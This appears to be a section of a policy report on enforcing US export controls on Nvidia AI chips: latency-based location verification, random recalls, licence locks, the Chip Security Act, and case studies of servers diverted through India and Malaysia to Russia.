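If BIS recalled one in every 1,000 of the roughly 2.67 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia shipped in 2024, it would make about 2,670 requests. It would have a more than 99.9% chance of selecting at least one of the 7,984 H100s that Shreya, the Mumbai pharmaceutical distributor, sent to Russia. For a trader who diverted a single eight-chip server, the chance would be 0.8%. If each of the 300 small sellers in Yle's data had diverted one such server, BIS would expect to catch two or three of them.

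Avellar and Grunewald admit that a registry covering resales abroad would need help from foreign resellers and governments, who may refuse. They suggest starting the return requests in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Their examples don't include India, where Shreya was based.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Satellite positioning works badly for tracking chips because people can fake the signals and data-centre walls often block them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The alternative uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a new random number each time, so nobody can record an answer in advance. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the landmark checks the signature and times the reply.

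Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so a reply that takes t milliseconds means that the chip is at most this far away:

distance ≤ 100 km × t

Moscow is about 5,000 km from Mumbai, so a chip there would need at least 50 milliseconds to reply to a landmark server in Mumbai. If the rule for India accepted only replies within 30 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 3,000 km of Mumbai, which rules out all of Russia. Detours and network equipment add delay, which can make a chip look farther away than it is but not closer. A smuggler with a fast private line could approach the 50-millisecond minimum but not beat it.

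The method is much harder to use near Russia. St Petersburg is 300 km from Helsinki, so a server there could respond to a Helsinki landmark in about 3 milliseconds. Oulu, in northern Finland, is about 540 km from Helsinki, so if the response-time limit is long enough for chips in Oulu to pass, chips in St Petersburg would pass too. A second landmark in Oulu would solve this. Kazakhstan has a similar problem because its capital, Astana, is only about 450 km from the Russian city of Omsk.

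If honest replies vary by 10 milliseconds, the landmark has to allow for that variation, and a chip 1,000 km outside the permitted area could pass. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that replies bypass the server's own software and network. In simulations, replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to 260 km, and the system rejected every reply relayed over fibre from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, the relay had to be 2,000 km away for the system to reject every reply. The new design's precision would nearly be enough for Helsinki, but it needs new chips and special base stations nearby, and the simulated network carried no other traffic.

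Existing chips can run the simpler version of location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it has been demonstrated on H100s. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chip software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Spread over the 2.67 million chips Nvidia shipped in 2024, the landmarks would cost $1 to $5 per chip.

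The method relies on the key staying inside the chip, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract it. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, which worked in up to 100% of cases in small tests. Attackers could also break into the landmarks, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a protocol that still works when attackers control some of them.

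### Chips that need a licence to keep working

A government can use location checks to find out that a chip has been diverted, but the chip keeps working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a way to switch it off, an idea that researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security had discussed earlier that year. The regulator issues each chip a digitally signed licence for a certain amount of computing. The chip tracks its use and stops when it reaches the limit, and it stays off until the owner obtains a new licence.

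With 90-day licences, a server smuggled to Moscow would stop working within about three months of heavy use. Licences work best together with location checks, because otherwise a smuggler could renew the licence by giving an Indian address. The 2024 design aimed for a firmware update that Nvidia could send even to chips it had already sold, but a Russian owner would have no reason to install it.

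### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Senate version of the Chip Security Act, from Republican Tom Cotton, would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days and envisaged stronger protections later, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

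The committee's text is looser than most descriptions of the bill suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text lists about four kinds of "chip security mechanism", including timed location checks and on-site audits or inventories, and lets the Commerce Department decide which to require. Commerce has a year to act, and the mechanism must detect diversion only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips back in time for the visit, which is why nuclear inspectors value short notice.

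Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed to join the annual defence bill, endorsed it on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, though the final text was not yet public. Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up the act's aim as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but the act as Faisal describes it would let the Commerce Department choose inventory monitoring instead.

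Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software. Nvidia describes it as a small program on each server that reports on the chips' condition and confirms their identity cryptographically. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia did not say when the rule starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer who refuses.

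Voltgrid News also reports that the tool's identity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which came after the H100. The location data go to the customer, and BIS sees them when it does an audit. An honest cloud company could use the data to prove where its chips are, but a dishonest one would learn about a problem before BIS did.

### The servers sent through India

Shreya's servers could have travelled from Malaysia to Mumbai to Moscow without anyone switching them on. A chip that is switched off can't respond to a landmark server, so no location check would have flagged the shipments on the way. The earliest warning would have come after the first servers reached Russia, when a chip responded too slowly or not at all.

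If a rule had given buyers 60 days to connect their chips, servers that Shreya shipped in April 2024 would have missed their first check in June. An investigator might have needed another month to trace them, so BIS could have warned Dell and the Indian banks by the end of July. The warning would not have brought back the servers already in Moscow, but it could have stopped a large part of the trade, since Indian exports of such equipment to Russia were still very high in August.

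Whoever ran the landmarks, presumably Nvidia, would have received that alarm, but it is less clear who would have had to report it. A House amendment from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) puts the duty on people who hold a licence or other authorisation to export the chips. In 2024 nobody needed a licence to sell H100s in Malaysia or India. Shreya needed one to export to Russia, but a company smuggling servers would be unlikely to report itself.

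The alarm would still have changed the legal position of Shreya's suppliers. Once Dell learned that hundreds of servers from one order had stopped reporting, it would have had a red flag and a duty to ask questions before filling the next order.

A registry alone would have relied on Shreya to report accurately. But if it had listed Shreya as the owner, BIS could have asked the drug company where it was keeping a thousand AI servers. An inspector would have needed only one visit to a warehouse or office in Mumbai to check the answer.

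### The B300 servers in Malaysia

The strongest case for a registry is the 80 B300 servers that the Chinese reseller Runli Tech advertised in October 2026. If the offer was genuine, the chips were still in Malaysia, where an inspector could have looked for them. The servers contain 640 chips, which together have the computing power of nearly 2,200 H100s. A registry would have given BIS the names and addresses of everyone in Malaysia who held that many chips.

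BIS could have asked for a few of the chips back within 48 hours or sent someone to inspect them. Malaysia has required its own permit for exports of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, so its customs officers would have had grounds to stop the servers at the port. But BIS would have had to tell them which shipment to open, and they would have had to be willing to act.

A timed location check would have been less useful. Nvidia's tool can verify B300s because they belong to the Blackwell generation, but servers waiting for a buyer are normally switched off. Nvidia's new requirement also wouldn't have covered a trader with a warehouse, because it applies to companies that rent out chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a similar rule, under which cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners,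 but a reseller that buys from another reseller has no partner status to lose.

If the chips had needed licences to run, Runli Tech could still have shipped them, but its customer in Russia could have used them for a few months at most. Few people would pay full price for such chips, so a reliable lock might stop sellers from making these offers.

### Gaming cards and drone computers

WireScreen found that Runli Tech also sells the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card of its generation. On 5 July 2026, Runli advertised its own line of rugged laptops with RTX 4090 graphics for "military and special projects". The desktop card has a total processing performance of about 5,300, just over the US threshold of 4,800 for the strictest controls. The laptop version is roughly half as fast, and the RTX 4060, the best-selling card in Russia, is below 1,000.

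A tracking rule based on that threshold would therefore miss most gaming cards. Lowering the threshold would mean registering or locating the home computers of millions of people, which no bill proposes. Investigators would also learn very little from an alarm about one card, since people often resell their cards and take them when they move.

Jetson modules, the small Nvidia computers found in Russian drones and missiles, would be even harder to track. They fall far below the threshold. A drone builder can also load the software in a workshop and never connect the module to the internet, so a landmark server would receive no signal from it. A licence that needed renewal would stop the smuggled modules, but it would also stop farm robots and cameras that legitimately work offline.

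Records of first sales could help, but only after a weapon had been used. When Ukrainian investigators recover a module with a readable serial number, Nvidia could look up which distributor bought it and when, and the distributor could name its customer. Police trace guns in a similar way. One recovered drone might lead to a seller that was still supplying hundreds of modules.

### Chips already in Russia

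None of the proposals would do much about the thousands of H100s already in Russia. Their owners will not register them, return them to an embassy or install software that reports their location. The chips wear out slowly. At the American fleet's annual replacement rate of 0.45%, about 36 of Shreya's 7,984 H100s would fail each year, and 98% would still work after five years. Russian data centres probably have more failures, but the chips will become outdated well before most break.

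*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments use ordinary means to closely track the resale of H100s that have not yet disappeared, since these chips lack strong built-in controls. Millions of H100s are in countries where their owners can still lawfully sell them to a neighbour, and some of those neighbours will sell to Russia.

### Objections to tracking

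The number of untracked chips is the most serious practical problem. The 100,000 chips in Nvidia's tool are about 2% of the H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and the share is lower if newer models are included. Supporters of tracking can answer that a rule for new chips matters more each year, as faster chips replace old ones. That answer is reasonably good for Russia, where B300s are on offer.

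Owners can also keep their chips offline. Regulators could treat a failure to report as a failed check, but many legitimately held chips would fail too, because they are broken, in storage or in a secure building. If 1% of the 2.67 million chips from 2024 stopped reporting in a month, that would raise 26,700 alarms, more than three times the number of chips Shreya shipped. Investigators would have to look for patterns. If 8,000 chips from one order stopped reporting, that would justify a phone call, but eight from each of 3,000 customers would probably mean nothing.

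The worry about back doors is more justified for some proposals than others. According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products give Americans hidden access, which Nvidia denies. A location check only needs the chip to sign a number and gives nobody control over it, whereas a licence lock does give a government control. If Washington refused to renew the licences, or the licensing system failed, hospitals and banks abroad could lose their computing power. Buyers in India or the Gulf would have good reason to worry about that, even if they never intended to break the rules.

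CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, argues that location tracking adds little security risk because chips already report their temperature and power use. But the owner normally decides whether those reports leave the building, which makes the comparison less reassuring. The group's better point is that the industry wants proof "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, which nobody can supply without deploying the technology first.

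Critics also fear that tracking will push buyers towards Huawei. CAIS Action Fund disagrees, arguing that location checks would let Washington approve more exports because it could see where the chips ended up. That may be true for Malaysia or the UAE, but the argument does not apply to Russia because Washington bars chip sales there anyway.

Tracking costs little compared with the price of a chip, and Nvidia gives its tool away. Paperwork and delay are a bigger burden for honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained that the November licence rule was "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he would gladly adopt the tracking tool if it helped his customers get licences. For a company like his, tracking could be less of a burden than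 the paperwork and delay.

Location checks intrude on privacy less than most customer checks do. A landmark can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, and it collects no information about what the chip is computing or for whom. Nvidia's tool collects much more than location, including data on the chips' health, so a cloud company might reasonably want to know who else can read the data. Random returns reveal little, since an H100's memory loses its contents when the chip is unplugged.

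### Cheaper measures on the same cases

Sellers and investigators already had other ways to notice most of these shipments.

| Case | Earliest alarm from tracking | Cheaper measure | When it could have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreya's H100 servers | About June 2024, after the first servers reached Russia | Suppliers ask who the final buyer is; BIS watches Indian export records | Before the sale; or by summer 2024, when exports jumped |
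| B300 servers in Malaysia | September or October 2026, with a registry and inspections | Read the seller's public channel; require a licence for Malaysia | September 2026; or from 19 November 2026 |
| Gaming cards | None | Distributors question bulk orders | At the sale |
| Jetson modules | After someone recovers a weapon | Distributors question bulk orders | At the sale |
| Chips already in Russia | None, unless the maker built in a licence lock | Refuse repairs and spare parts | Already in effect, with limited results |

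Shreya's case is the strongest evidence against the claim that only tracking can work. Anyone watching India's exports to Russia could have seen the jump in June 2024, at about the time the chips would have failed a location check. Shipment records also listed the seller and the hardware model. American officials had evidently noticed something by September, when they warned Indian banks.

Better customer checks would have come even earlier, before the sale. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches company filings for hidden owners and links to restricted firms. Such a search could have shown that Shreya was founded in Moscow, but only if Dell or its distributor had learned that Shreya was the buyer. They note that the software cannot follow a chip after it is sold.

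Nvidia has started to use its control over scarce chips for the same purpose. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before allocating chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia risks little by doing this while demand exceeds supply, but its power will weaken if customers can one day buy all the chips they want elsewhere.

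Tracking's main advantage over trade records is that suspects cannot delete the evidence the way Moscow deleted its customs data. If a chip does not respond, the manufacturer can still see that the response is missing and use the chip's serial number to trace its first buyer.
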